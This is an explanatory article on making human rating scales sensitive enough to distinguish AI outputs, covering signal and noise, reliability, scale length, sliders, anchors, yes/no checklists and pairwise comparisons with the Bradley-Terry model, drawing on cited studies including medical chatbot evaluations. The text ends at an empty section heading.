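# How to make human rating scales sensitive enough to tell AI outputs apart

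## What it means for a rating scale to be sensitive

A rating scale is an ordered set of answers, such as the whole numbers from 1 to 7, from which a person picks one to record a judgement. Researchers and AI companies use rating scales when no automatic check is good enough, for instance to find out whether a summary reads coherently or whether a piece of medical advice is safe. Raters score the outputs, and researchers compare the average scores. The comparison is useful only if better outputs get higher scores, by a margin that the raters' inconsistency would not easily produce. A scale is sensitive to the degree that this holds, and scales are often not very sensitive. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) reviews about twenty years of criticism of how researchers evaluate machine-written text, and concludes that human evaluations have high variance and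 rarely replicate.

*How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* (Kara and Işık, 2026) tested three chatbots, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on thirty questions that patients ask after spinal surgery. Three neurosurgeons read the ninety answers in random order, without knowing which chatbot had written each one. They scored accuracy from 1 ("incorrect or misleading") to 4 ("fully correct and medically appropriate"), and also scored clarity, completeness, relevance and patient safety. They had a written guide to what each number meant.

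Raters in such a study score prompt-response pairs. Each pair consists of one prompt (the question or instruction given to the model) and one model's output to it, so thirty questions and three chatbots make ninety pairs. The score depends on the numbers on the scale, the wording of the question to the raters, the instructions, and the raters themselves. Together, these make up the "rating instrument". Strictly speaking, sensitivity is a property of the whole instrument, since the same seven numbers may work well with trained raters and badly with hurried ones.

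### The parts of a score

A simple sum describes what goes into a single score:

score = true quality − severity of the rater + everything else

"True quality" here means the average score a pair would get if every suitable rater scored it. Severity is a rater's tendency to score lower than other raters, whatever the output. "Everything else" includes lapses of attention, a rater's particular liking for this one answer, and rounding to a whole number. Suppose an answer has a true quality of 5.2 on a seven-point scale and its rater is 0.6 points harsher than average. If everything else adds 0.4, the rater gives the answer a 5.

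Differences in rater severity are easy to find in real data. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) re-analysed scores that 15 trained raters gave to news summaries, on seven-point scales, for an OpenAI research project. Most raters were close to average, but three were consistently lenient and three others were mostly severe. If a lenient rater scores one model and a severe rater scores another, two equally good models get different averages.

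To compare the parts of the sum, we need to measure how much each one varies. The usual measure is variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. It is in scale points and is roughly the typical distance of a score from the mean. Scores of 3, 5, 5 and 7 have a mean of 5, a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. Variance is convenient here because, when the parts of a sum are unrelated to one another, their variances add up to the variance of the sum, which is not true of standard deviations.

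variance of scores = variance of quality + variance of severity + variance of everything else

A scale's sensitivity is the size of the signal relative to the noise, where the signal is the variance in ratings that comes from differences in quality and the noise is the rest of the variance. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, expresses this as the ratio of the two variances. He relates the signal to the distinctions that the measurement is supposed to make, which "may be completely lost" if the signal is weak relative to the noise. In the spinal surgery study, differences between the answers accounted for about a quarter of the variance in a single surgeon's accuracy scores, so the signal was about a third the size of the noise.

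Rater severity does not always count as noise. If every rater scores every output, a harsh rater lowers all the scores by the same amount, and the ranking stays the same. Severity becomes a problem when different raters score different outputs, or when the goal is to measure how good a model is in absolute terms, not just which model is best.

The idea of splitting a score in this way comes from educational testing, where early twentieth-century theorists treated an observed score as a true score plus an error (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2024, *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*). In 1972, Lee Cronbach and three colleagues published the standard account of how to divide that error among its sources, such as the choice of essay topic and the choice of examiner.

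Kirshner and Guyatt (1985), in *A methodological framework for assessing health indices*, distinguished instruments that discriminate between people, instruments that evaluate change over time, and instruments that predict an outcome. They argued that the requirements for these purposes compete. For example, if all patients report the same pain before an operation and the same relief after it, a question about pain detects the change very well but doesn't tell the patients apart. Guyatt, Kirshner and Jaeschke (1992), in *Measuring health status*, reduced the requirements for any instrument to validity and a high ratio of signal to noise, where the signal depends on the instrument's purpose. Telling AI outputs apart requires an instrument that discriminates. *Signal and Noise* (2025) computed the same ratio for 30 AI benchmarks and found that those with a higher ratio were more reliable guides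 for developers making decisions from small experiments.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

If every rater gives every output a 5, the raters agree perfectly, but their ratings have no sensitivity because identical scores cannot reflect differences in quality. Suppose instead that one rater gives four outputs scores of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a harsher rater gives the same four 2, 3, 4 and 5. They never give the same output the same score, but they rank the outputs identically, and their average scores separate all four.

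Agreement is the degree to which raters give the same number. Reliability is the degree to which the ordering of the outputs would repeat if other raters of the same kind scored them. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026), in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, define reliability as an instrument's ability to distinguish between the things measured. They complain, as do Vanbelle and colleagues, that researchers keep using the two words interchangeably.

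Reliability is much closer to sensitivity than agreement is. A reliability coefficient is normally the signal's share of the total variance, so it can be calculated from the signal-to-noise ratio, and vice versa. Reliability and sensitivity still differ, because a coefficient summarises a whole set of outputs, and the distinctions that matter may lie in one part of it. If five of fifty answers are gibberish, raters who spot those five and score the rest more or less alike can produce a respectable coefficient, even though they may be unable to rank the forty-five answers that the study was about.

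Hankins (2008), in *How discriminating are discriminative instruments?*, made a similar argument against the health researchers' framework. In an invented example, ten people fill in two five-point scales. Their answers spread over all five points on one scale, but on the other, eight of the ten people score 1, so their scores don't distinguish them. The two scales nevertheless agree substantially with each other. Hankins proposed counting the pairs of people with different scores and dividing by the largest possible number of such pairs, which gives 0.93 for the first scale and 0.43 for the second. This index catches something that a reliability coefficient can miss, but it measures only dispersion, the spread of scores whatever its cause. Raters who chose scores at random would use the five points about evenly and get an index close to the maximum of 1. Hankins accepts that scores can discriminate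 inconsistently, and therefore wants the index used alongside reliability, not in place of it.

Validity, a separate property, is whether the quality that raises the scores is the one the researchers meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is consistent but wrong. A constant error like this wouldn't affect comparisons between outputs. Raters who unwittingly reward length would be a worse problem, because their scores could be highly sensitive and repeatable while measuring the wrong thing. Kara and Işık checked for this and found no relation between an answer's word count and its accuracy score, though longer answers scored slightly lower on overall quality. Redesigning an instrument to make its results more stable could also make it less valid. *Finding Replicable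 Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a study of how to get repeatable rankings of translation systems, notes that reducing the variance of a ranking could bias it away from the true one.

### Telling outputs apart and telling models apart

The discussion so far has been about telling single outputs apart, but researchers often want to know which model is better. The object of measurement, meaning whatever the scores are supposed to distinguish, can be either the prompt-response pair or the whole model. An instrument may distinguish pairs well and models badly, or the reverse.

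This is because some of the variance is signal for one purpose and noise for another. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about wound care well and one about back pain poorly. That difference is useful for sorting answers, but it adds noise to a ranking of chatbots, since a different thirty questions might have favoured a different chatbot. The signal for ranking, which is the difference between the chatbots' average quality, may be tiny.

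Brennan (1993) showed in *Some Measurement Characteristics of Aggregated Versus Individual Scores* that a test can be less reliable for comparing schools than for comparing students. This contradicted the conventional wisdom that a test too unreliable for judging individual students could still be used to judge groups, because averages are steadier. On a 60-question mathematics test with about 145 students per school, the reliability coefficient was .92 for students and only .86 for schools. Students within a school varied about twenty times as much as the schools did, so a school's average depended heavily on which students happened to take the test that year. By Brennan's formula, with 30 students per school, the coefficient would stay at .92 for students but drop to about .57 for schools.

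The warning about schools and their students also applies to models and their outputs, with one difference. Schools have different students, whereas researchers usually give all models the same prompts. A hard prompt therefore lowers every model's ratings and doesn't affect the comparison. The comparison is still affected when one model does better on some prompts and another does better on others. There was probably a good deal of this variation in the spinal surgery study, where a question that one chatbot answered accurately was not necessarily answered accurately by another. But because the raters were so noisy, some of the apparent variation will have come from them.

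Conversely, ratings can rank systems dependably even when raters agree poorly on individual outputs. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, had 60 people rate the coherence of summaries from four AI systems and a set of reference summaries on a seven-point scale. Agreement on individual summaries was poor, with a coefficient of 0.22 where 1 is perfect. They then repeatedly split the data into halves that shared neither raters nor documents, and found a correlation of 0.96 between the five average scores from one half and those from the other. The averages ranged widely, from 3.5 to 5.3, and each was based on 300 judgements, so much noise could cancel out. These data would be a poor basis for picking the better of two particular summaries, but they rank the five sources quite dependably.

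### Four conditions for sensitivity

Scores can separate outputs or models only if the outputs differ in quality, the scale has room to show the difference, raters respond to it in similar ways, and there are enough ratings.

Sensitivity depends on how much the outputs differ, as well as on the scale. A scale that easily separates a weak model from a strong one may fail to separate two strong ones. Steen and Markert studied coherence and repetition instead of the more common question of fluency, partly because recent systems already wrote so fluently that raters would have struggled to tell them apart. However, sensitivity still depends on the ratio of signal to noise. In *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability*, experts in the second of two studies saw the patients as more alike than those in the first, which reduced the signal. The noise fell in the same proportion,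 so the reliability coefficient hardly changed, going from 0.43 to 0.44.

A rating scale has a ceiling effect when scores pile up at the top, so that good and very good outputs look the same. In the spinal surgery study, 207 of the 270 accuracy ratings were the maximum of 4, the three chatbots' averages lay between 3.69 and 3.84, and there was no significant difference between them. The scores alone can't show whether the chatbots were equally accurate or whether a rating of "fully correct" covered both adequate and excellent answers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish ran into the same ambiguity with their 15 raters, most of whom used the low numbers sparingly and tended to give 7s. A longer scale doesn't always help. Most of the repetition ratings that Steen and Markert collected were also 7s, but there a 7 meant no repetition at all, so no output could have earned a higher score.

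Raters can notice a difference between two outputs and still not record it in the same way. Some show centrality, a habit of keeping to the middle of the scale. A rater who uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale makes large differences look small. Raters with opposing preferences are more damaging. If half of them prefer thorough answers and half prefer short ones, two answers that differ in exactly this respect may get the same average, even though each rater is perfectly consistent.

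The number of ratings matters because noise that varies independently from rater to rater partly cancels in an average. With three raters, its variance falls to a third. In the spinal surgery study, the signal in one surgeon's accuracy ratings was a third of the noise, so signal and noise should be equal in the average of three. Kara and Işık do report a coefficient of 0.50 for that average, up from 0.25 for one surgeon. For relevance, the coefficient rose from 0.15 to only 0.35, which is still poor. More surgeons would raise both figures, but they would not make up for having asked only thirty questions. They could also do little about the ceiling, because if nearly everyone gives both answers a 4, the averages stay close together however many people rate them.

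## Choosing the response format: points, sliders or yes/no questions

A rater can score an AI answer by choosing a number, moving a slider or answering a checklist of yes/no questions. Most evaluations use numbered scales. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (2026), a review of studies in which people judged AI systems' medical answers, found that scales most often had five points and that few studies used checklists. Researchers tend to call any numbered scale a Likert scale, after Rensis Likert, who introduced a five-point scale of agreement in 1932.

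### What extra options can add

A rater with k options can sort answers into at most k groups, so one rating carries at most log₂ k bits of information: 1 bit for a yes/no question, 2.3 for five points, 2.8 for seven and 6.7 for whole numbers from 0 to 100. Raters reach the maximum only if they use all the options equally often and never make a mistake. If nearly every answer gets a 4 or a 5, a five-point scale provides little more information than a yes/no question could.

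The cost of having few options is rounding. Suppose a rater's impressions of a set of answers vary along a line from 0 to 100 with a variance of 400, half of it signal and half noise. The rater has to report each impression as one of several equal steps. Rounding to steps of width w adds an error with a variance of about w²/12, so the signal's share of the total variance depends on the number of options as follows:

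| Options | Width of a step | Variance added by rounding | Signal's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 33 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 14.3 | 17 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 0.49 |
| 101 | about 1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

Extra options help most when raters are already consistent. Going from five options to 101 gains very little here, because the rater's own inconsistency adds much more noise than rounding does. A more consistent rater, with a signal of 360 out of the 400, would gain more, with the signal's share rising from 0.83 to 0.90.

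Even these small gains depend on raters being able to use the finer steps without making new errors. Someone who can't tell a 63 from a 68 will choose between them arbitrarily. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* summarises a 1980 review by Cox, which described a trade-off between signal and noise. More options capture more real variation, but they also add error if people can't use them properly. Cox thought that two or three options were too few and that more than nine were not worthwhile, though no single number suited every purpose.

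Averaging over raters makes up for some of the rounding. If an answer's quality lies between a 5 and a 6, some raters will give it a 5 and others a 6, and the average will fall in between. This only works if the raters' impressions fall on both sides of the boundary between two options. In Kara and Işık's spinal surgery study, most accuracy ratings were at the maximum. To separate the better answers, the surgeons would have needed more options at the top of the scale rather than the bottom, and differences between the answers that they could see.

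### What surveys have found

In the classic experiment on scale length, Preston and Colman (2000, *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*) asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited on five aspects of service, such as promptness. Each person answered the same five questions eleven times, once with each scale length from two to eleven points and once on a scale from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated all the ratings.

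The correlation between the two occasions was 0.88 for the two-point scale, 0.86 for three points, 0.91 for five, 0.93 for seven and 0.94 for eight and nine. It fell slightly, to 0.90, for the 0–100 scale. The two- and three-point scales did significantly worse than the scales with six to ten points. The five- and seven-point scales did not differ significantly.

Preston and Colman also tested how clearly each scale separated the third of respondents who had given their shop or restaurant the highest overall marks from the third who had given the lowest, which is close to a test of sensitivity. The test statistic, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by its standard error, was 16.8 for three points, 20.8 for both five and seven, and 23.7 for nine. The only significant differences were that the three-point scale did worse than the nine-point and 0–100 scales. Respondents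 liked the ten-point scale best overall, followed by seven and nine. They felt the 0–100 scale let them express themselves most fully, but also found it the slowest and hardest to use.

*Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* (Simms, Zelazny and colleagues, 2019) examined the same question in a larger sample of more than 1,300 people, using a personality questionnaire. Scales with two to five options were less precise than those with six, and adding more than six brought no gain. *Does the Number of Response Options Matter for the BFI-2?* (Rakhshani, Donnellan and colleagues, 2024), a conceptual replication with samples of 893 and 1,213 people, found little reason to choose between five, six and seven points.

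In *How continuous is continuous enough?*, Yang, Sung and Chou (2026) gave a careers questionnaire to 3,434 Taiwanese pupils in ten formats, ranging from a five-point scale to a continuous line. Reliability rose quickly up to between seven and eight options, then more slowly, and was highest for the 101-point scale and the line. For interest in practical work, the least reliably measured of the six interests, it was 0.63 with five points, 0.73 with seven and 0.84 with the line. Yang and colleagues think earlier researchers underestimated continuous formats because they grouped the responses into categories before analysing them.

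However, higher reliability of this kind may not mean better measurement. In *Spurious Reliability Increase?*, Hubatka, Cígler and Elek (2026) gave 846 people questionnaires with two, six or ten response options. One of these, the Height Inventory, measures height through questions such as whether people often have to stand on tiptoe to see, so the researchers could compare the scores with people's actual height. The longer scales were more reliable than the two-point scale, but their scores did not match actual height any better. The researchers suspect that some of the extra reliability comes from habits in using the scale. A person who likes extreme answers gives them to one question after another, which makes the answers more consistent but no more informative about height.

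In these surveys each person described themselves or their own experience, and the reliability coefficients measured whether a person's answers were consistent with one another. A habit of giving high marks counts as signal in such coefficients, but when several raters score the same AI output, it is a difference in severity and often counts as noise. The earlier research on agreement between raters that Preston and Colman review is therefore more relevant to AI evaluation. Bendig found in 1954 that agreement hardly changed between three and nine points and was lower at eleven. A 1985 computer simulation by Cicchetti and two colleagues found that agreement improved up to seven points, with no substantial gain after that, even with 100 points.

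Seven points is a sensible default for a single overall judgement, but a researcher who already has a good five-point scale would gain little by switching to seven.

### Sliders and visual-analogue scales

A slider is a line with a handle that the rater drags, usually between 0 and 100. A visual-analogue scale is a blank line that the rater clicks. Unlike the blank line, a slider has a starting position, and raters may not move the handle far enough from it. Both formats almost remove rounding error, but they don't make people's judgements any finer, since "having a precise scale does not mean people can make precise estimates" (Simms, quoted in the University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree*, 2019).

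The most useful comparison for AI researchers is in *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024). Crowdworkers rated how positive or negative the writers of 100 Amazon product reviews felt, using a seven-point scale, a slider or a visual-analogue scale. Each had a single and a dual version. In the dual version, workers rated negative and positive feelings separately, or ticked a box for neutral. Each review received ten ratings in each of the six formats.

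They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the things rated. The ICC for a single rating, called ICC(1), came out as follows:

| Format | Single version | Dual version |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-point scale | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Slider | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Visual-analogue scale | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The seven-point scale and the slider performed equally well, and splitting the question in two made both worse. The differences shrink when ratings are averaged. For the mean of ten ratings, the three single formats had ICCs of 0.96, 0.96 and 0.94. Their averages also correlated almost equally well with the reviewers' own star ratings (0.88 for all three).

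Han and colleagues nevertheless recommend the slider. Workers were fastest with it, and with only one rating per review, it came closest to a ranking from best-worst scaling, a more expensive method in which people repeatedly pick the best and worst of four items. These are reasonable grounds for choosing a slider when the budget covers only one rating per item, but they are weaker when several people rate each output.

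The ICC of 0.74 is a poor guide to what an AI study should expect, because the texts in this experiment were customer reviews written by people. Telling whether a customer liked a product is easier than judging whether an AI answer is correct, complete and helpful, and the reviews ranged from furious to delighted, which made them easier to tell apart. When the same researchers used the slider to collect ratings of 8,000 chat replies, about three-quarters of them from AI models, the correlation between raters was only about 0.3. The ranking of the formats is more likely to carry over, since crowdworkers use the same screens and mice whatever they are rating, but this is still a guess because the researchers did not try the other formats on the chat replies.

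There is also little support for visual-analogue scales elsewhere. *Do visual analogue scales perform better than Likert-type scales?* (Šragová, Cígler and colleagues, 2024) found that they were slower than ordinary numbered scales and no better on any measure of reliability or validity it tested. The main evidence in their favour comes from Yang and colleagues' study of pupils.

### Does it matter whether the top number is 5, 10 or 100?

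In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a scale's numeric range separately from its number of options. Twelve graduate students scored 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, in sessions about a week or more apart. The items came from six benchmarks, and the tasks included rating the toxicity of sentences and the quality of AI answers. Raters could use decimals on every scale, so someone who wanted to give 73 out of 100 could give the equivalent 3.65 out of 5.

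The ICC for the average of all twelve raters was 0.957 on the 0–5 scale, 0.941 on 0–10 and 0.953 on 0–100. Averaging twelve people's ratings removes most of the noise, which makes the differences between the scales look smaller. These figures imply single-rater ICCs of about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63. On this evidence, the 0–10 scale was slightly less reliable than the other two.

The pattern did not hold for every task. The 0–100 scale did best for summaries of news articles (0.963, against 0.930 for 0–5) but worst for AI answers to open-ended questions (0.862, against 0.899). There were only 25 items of each kind, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The paper's headline result, that 0–5 is the best scale, is about how closely automated judges match people, not how well people distinguish outputs.

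### Anchors, labels and the midpoint

An anchor is a written description of what a point on the scale means. Some scales have anchors only at the ends, like Preston and Colman's, which ran from "very poor" to "very good". The surgeons in Kara and Işık's study had a description for every number.

Experiments on short labels have found small effects or none. In *The Length and Verbal Labels Do Not Matter*, an experiment with 1,044 people, Cígler, Hubatka and colleagues (2024) varied how extreme the end labels of a five-point scale were and whether the points in between had labels. They concluded that neither mattered. In an earlier study by Weng, labelling every point made people's answers more stable over time in one set of data but not in another, according to MeasuringU's *Do Too Many Response Options Confuse People?*

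These experiments tested labels on questions that people answered about themselves, where it matters little that one person's "strongly agree" is another's "agree". Raters of AI outputs, however, need a common standard. Han and colleagues describe one reviewer who gives five stars to anything that isn't bad and another who saves five stars for products that exceed expectations. Both could keep their own standards with a label such as "very good", whereas an anchor such as "correct, with nothing important missing" at least gives them the same thing to look for. This is a good reason to expect anchors to reduce differences in severity, but the labelling experiments didn't test whether they do.

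Anchors also determine which differences a scale can show. If the models in a study are all fairly good and three of the five anchors describe bad answers, nearly all the outputs will fall on the other two points. It is better to write the anchors after reading a sample of outputs, and to put most of the boundaries where the outputs differ. The steps then won't represent equal differences in quality, but they may not have been equal anyway. On the seven-point scale for reviews, "slightly negative" may not be as far from "moderately negative" as that is from "strongly negative".

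An odd number of points creates a midpoint, which Cox preferred when a neutral position makes sense. It does for a review, which can be neither positive nor negative. It makes less sense for the accuracy of an AI answer, where "average" doesn't specify what the average is taken over, and a vague midpoint lets hesitant raters avoid a decision. An even number of points would force them to choose a side even when they don't know enough to do so. A simpler solution is to define the midpoint as clearly as the other points and provide a separate "can't judge" button.

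### Replacing a scale with a checklist

The alternative to a better scale is to ask many small questions. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes how a team at Google did this for AI answers about diabetes, heart disease and obesity. The team started with ordinary rating questions and, over several rounds, broke each one down into specific yes/no questions. They called the result a Precise Boolean rubric ("Boolean" means yes/no).

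The full list of questions was too long for people to complete for every answer, so an adaptive version keeps only the questions relevant to the answer being rated. Three medical experts voted on which questions were relevant. Automatic selection with Google's Gemini model was right 77% of the time, which was accurate enough to keep the gain in reliability.

Raters agreed with each other significantly more on the yes/no questions than on the Likert questions, as measured by ICC. The adaptive version had about the same agreement as the full list and took about half as long as the Likert questions, saving time for both experts and non-experts. More questions can take less time because a specific question can be much quicker to answer than a broad one that requires weighing up an entire response.

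The team then tested whether each format would detect answers that they had deliberately made worse. They chose 141 people with conditions such as diabetes or severe obesity from a larger health study, and had an AI model answer health questions for each person twice. The first time, the model had all the person's health data. The second time, the team left out the key measurements and told the model not to use personal data. They scored both answers in both formats and subtracted the second score from the first. The difference was consistently large and positive with the yes/no questions, but smaller and inconsistent with the Likert questions.

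This is a direct test of sensitivity, and other researchers could easily copy the design. But the scores came from an automated rater, so the result may not hold for human raters. The damage was also well suited to detection by a checklist. If some questions are about whether the response uses the person's health data, removing that data will almost automatically change several answers from yes to no. A fairer test would include damage that the checklist wasn't designed to catch, such as a subtle error of reasoning.

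### Is it the yes/no format that helps?

Google's team made at least three changes at once. They gave raters two answer options instead of several, many questions instead of a few, and specific questions instead of broad ones. The results don't show which change produced the gain, but there is reason to doubt that it was the switch to two options, because two-option formats were consistently among the least reliable in the survey experiments.

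Having more questions could alone explain a lot. Averaging over questions reduces noise, just as averaging over raters does. If ten questions were each as noisy as one surgeon's accuracy rating in the spinal surgery study, and their errors were unrelated, averaging them would raise the signal's share of the variance from 0.25 to 0.77. Real gains would be smaller, because a rater who likes an answer may give it the benefit of the doubt on every question.

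Adding questions can improve reliability more than adding options. In Yang and colleagues' simulations with 200 respondents, a test of 11 three-option questions had a reliability of 0.81. Replacing the three options with a continuous scale raised it to 0.86, while keeping three options and increasing the number of questions to 21 raised it to 0.90. INPSY's *How do questionnaires measure?* (2026), an account of the height study by its authors' research institute, also suggests that it may be better to add questions than options, since yes/no questions are quick to answer.

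Precise questions probably help as well. Raters have less room to disagree about whether an answer mentions a particular side effect than about whether it is "thorough". To separate the effect of the wording from that of the answer format, researchers could give raters the same specific questions with yes/no answers and with five-point answers, and compare both with a single broad question. If the specific questions did equally well in both formats, the benefit would come from how the questions were written.

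Reducing a graded score to a yes/no verdict lost little information about flattery in one study of AI models. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, had an automated judge score 8,830 responses from Google's models from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, meaning how far the model went to please the user. The judge also scored how fully the model refused or complied with the request, and Keough converted that score into a verdict of "refused" or "complied". The verdict explained only 29% of the variance in the sycophancy scores, but even the full refusal score could explain no more than 35%. Most of the variance was left unexplained because refusal and flattery are different things.

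Adding up yes/no answers has other weaknesses. A fatal mistake counts the same as a minor omission unless the researchers assign weights, which brings back the broad judgement they were trying to avoid. The total also doesn't reflect how well the AI's response does something, whether its parts fit together, or anything that isn't on the list. Metwally and McDuff themselves accept that the more nuanced rating from a Likert scale is sometimes useful.

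### One vague question rewritten in two ways

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" and raters see the reply with this question:

*How good is this answer? (1 = very poor, 5 = very good)*

One rater may be thinking of accuracy and another of tone. A lenient rater might give a 5 to anything correct. An anchored version first narrows the question to one quality, such as how well the answer would help this user to decide safely, and then describes each point:

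| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Following the answer could seriously harm the user |
| 2 | There is a factual error, but not a dangerous one |
| 3 | Everything is correct, but something the user needs to know is missing |
| 4 | Everything is correct, and it covers what any user in this position needs to know |
| 5 | As for 4, and the answer also deals with the user's own tablets or asks which ones they are |

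Three of the five points are for answers without errors, since most answers from a good model will have none. The midpoint has a definite meaning, so raters can no longer use it as a vague "average" to avoid making a judgment. They still have to decide what the user needs to know, and they may disagree.

A checklist settles that in advance:

1. Does the answer mention that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure?
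2. Does it warn that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys when taken with some blood pressure tablets?
3. Does it suggest a painkiller that is usually safer, such as paracetamol?
4. Does it ask which tablets the user takes, or recommend checking with a pharmacist or doctor?
5. Is it free of dangerous advice?
6. Does it answer the question within the first two sentences?

A checklist total can rank a dangerous reply above a correct one. For example, one reply covers everything on the list but recommends a dangerously high dose of paracetamol. It scores 5 out of 6 on the checklist and 1 on the anchored scale. A second reply is short and correct but doesn't mention kidneys or another painkiller. It scores 4 out of 6 on the checklist and 3 on the anchored scale.

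The researchers could easily fix this by giving a score of zero to any reply that fails question 5. It is harder to separate two replies that both score 6 when one is clear and the other rambles. For that, they could add a question about clarity or ask for one anchored overall rating after the checklist. The overall rating would also let raters record faults that aren't on the checklist.

The checklist takes more work to prepare, because a question about wine stains would need a different one. Having different checklists isn't a problem when comparing models on the same prompts, since the same checks apply to every model. But the checks must be hard enough for some of the models to fail. If every reply mentions blood pressure, question 1 adds a point to every total and doesn't help tell the models apart.

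## Rating outputs one at a time or against each other

In all the formats described so far, the rater scores one output at a time. A rater can also compare two or more outputs for the same prompt and choose between them. A harsh rater and a lenient one can then agree on which output is better, even if they would score it differently. But researchers learn less about how good each output is, and they may need many more judgements.

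### Four ways to ask for a judgement

Suppose four chatbots answer the question about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets. With single ratings, a rater reads and scores each answer on its own.

In a pairwise choice, the rater reads two answers side by side and picks the better one. Some studies also allow a tie, or let the rater say whether an answer is "better" or "much better". Four answers make six pairs to compare. Researchers can count the wins or use them to estimate a score for each answer.

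In best-worst scaling, the rater reads all four answers and picks the best and the worst. These two choices settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. An answer's score is the share of times raters chose it as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst. If six of ten raters call an answer the best and one calls it the worst, it scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

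In magnitude estimation, researchers give a reference answer a value such as 100, and the rater scores other answers in proportion to it. An answer that seems twice as good gets 200, and one that seems half as good gets 50. Researchers usually analyse the logarithms of these scores, so that doubling and halving count as equal steps in opposite directions.

### What a comparison cancels

If one rater judges answers A and B, the rater's severity is the same for both and drops out of the difference between the scores:

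score of A − score of B = quality of A − quality of B + everything else for A − everything else for B

As far as severity is concerned, comparisons therefore have no special advantage over single ratings in which every rater scores every output.

Raters differ in other ways that subtraction doesn't remove. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts score Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and later compare the same paintings in pairs. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of ratings and another in 81%, so a one-point difference meant different things to them. Raters also change their own standards. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) asked crowdworkers to score the same words and phrases twice on a nine-point scale. 37% of the scores changed, by an average of 1.27 points.

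Seeing two outputs together can also make raters more consistent. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked the errors in machine translations. When two translations of a passage contained the same error, the translators often marked it in one and missed it in the other. For Chinese–English, they marked shared errors consistently 27% of the time when they saw one translation at a time, and 68% of the time when they saw two side by side. For English–German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%.

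### Turning wins into scores

The standard way to turn pairwise choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output or model a quality q, and assumes that the probability of A beating B is:

P(A beats B) = exp(q_A) / (exp(q_A) + exp(q_B))

Here exp(q) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power q. The odds of A beating B therefore depend only on the difference between their qualities.

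Suppose model A wins 75 of 100 comparisons with model B, and B wins 60 of 100 with model C. The odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 1.5 to 1 for B over C. The natural logarithms of these odds, 1.10 and 0.41, are the differences in quality. If we set C at 0, B is at 0.41 and A at about 1.50. The predicted odds of A beating C are 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time, although nobody compared the two. With more models and results, a computer finds the quality scores that make the observed wins most likely.

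Each choice records only which answer was better, so the model estimates the size of the difference from how consistently raters prefer one answer. That may not be a good guide to how much better the answer is. If A wins every comparison, its estimated advantage is infinite, whether A is far better or B just has a spelling mistake that everybody notices.

### What comparisons lose

The Bradley-Terry model can't show whether outputs are good in absolute terms, because adding 10 to every output's quality leaves its predictions unchanged. A dangerous answer can still win if the other answer is worse. Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by also using single ratings. They converted the comparison results back to a scale from 1 to 5 using paintings whose scores the experts agreed on.

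Win rates can also hide rare but serious failures. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) point out in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that people may reasonably reject a system that wins more than half of its comparisons if it sometimes fails catastrophically.

The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of outputs, since n outputs make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four models make 6 pairs per prompt, and 17 make 136. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, used 42,000 pairwise comparisons to evaluate replies from 16 AI models and from people across 300 conversations. Rating each reply once would have taken 5,100 judgements.

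Researchers don't have to compare every pair. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) arranged six models' answers to each prompt in a circle and compared each answer only with its two neighbours, which cut the number of pairs from 15 to 6. The Bradley-Terry model can still place all six models on one scale, though its estimates are less precise for pairs that weren't compared directly.

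In Zhao and colleagues' study, the experts spent about 108 hours comparing paintings, even though they compared only half of the possible pairs, and about 7 hours rating them. The comparisons were more reliable, with an average correlation of 0.74 between two experts' rankings, against 0.62 for the ratings. But by the usual formula, the mean of two experts' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.77. Two experts needed about an hour in total to rate the paintings, while one expert needed about seven hours to compare them. Hiring more raters would have been a much cheaper way to get the same reliability, although the experts could probably have made fewer comparisons without losing much.

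Allowing ties causes a further problem because each rater must decide how big a difference has to be before it counts. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, five people compared 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When two raters both picked a side, they agreed well. Forcing a choice avoids these disagreements but can suggest a preference where there is none. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) re-examined a finding about AI models' own preferences that was based on forced choices. The finding did not hold up once the models had an option for indifference.

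### Do comparisons separate similar systems better?

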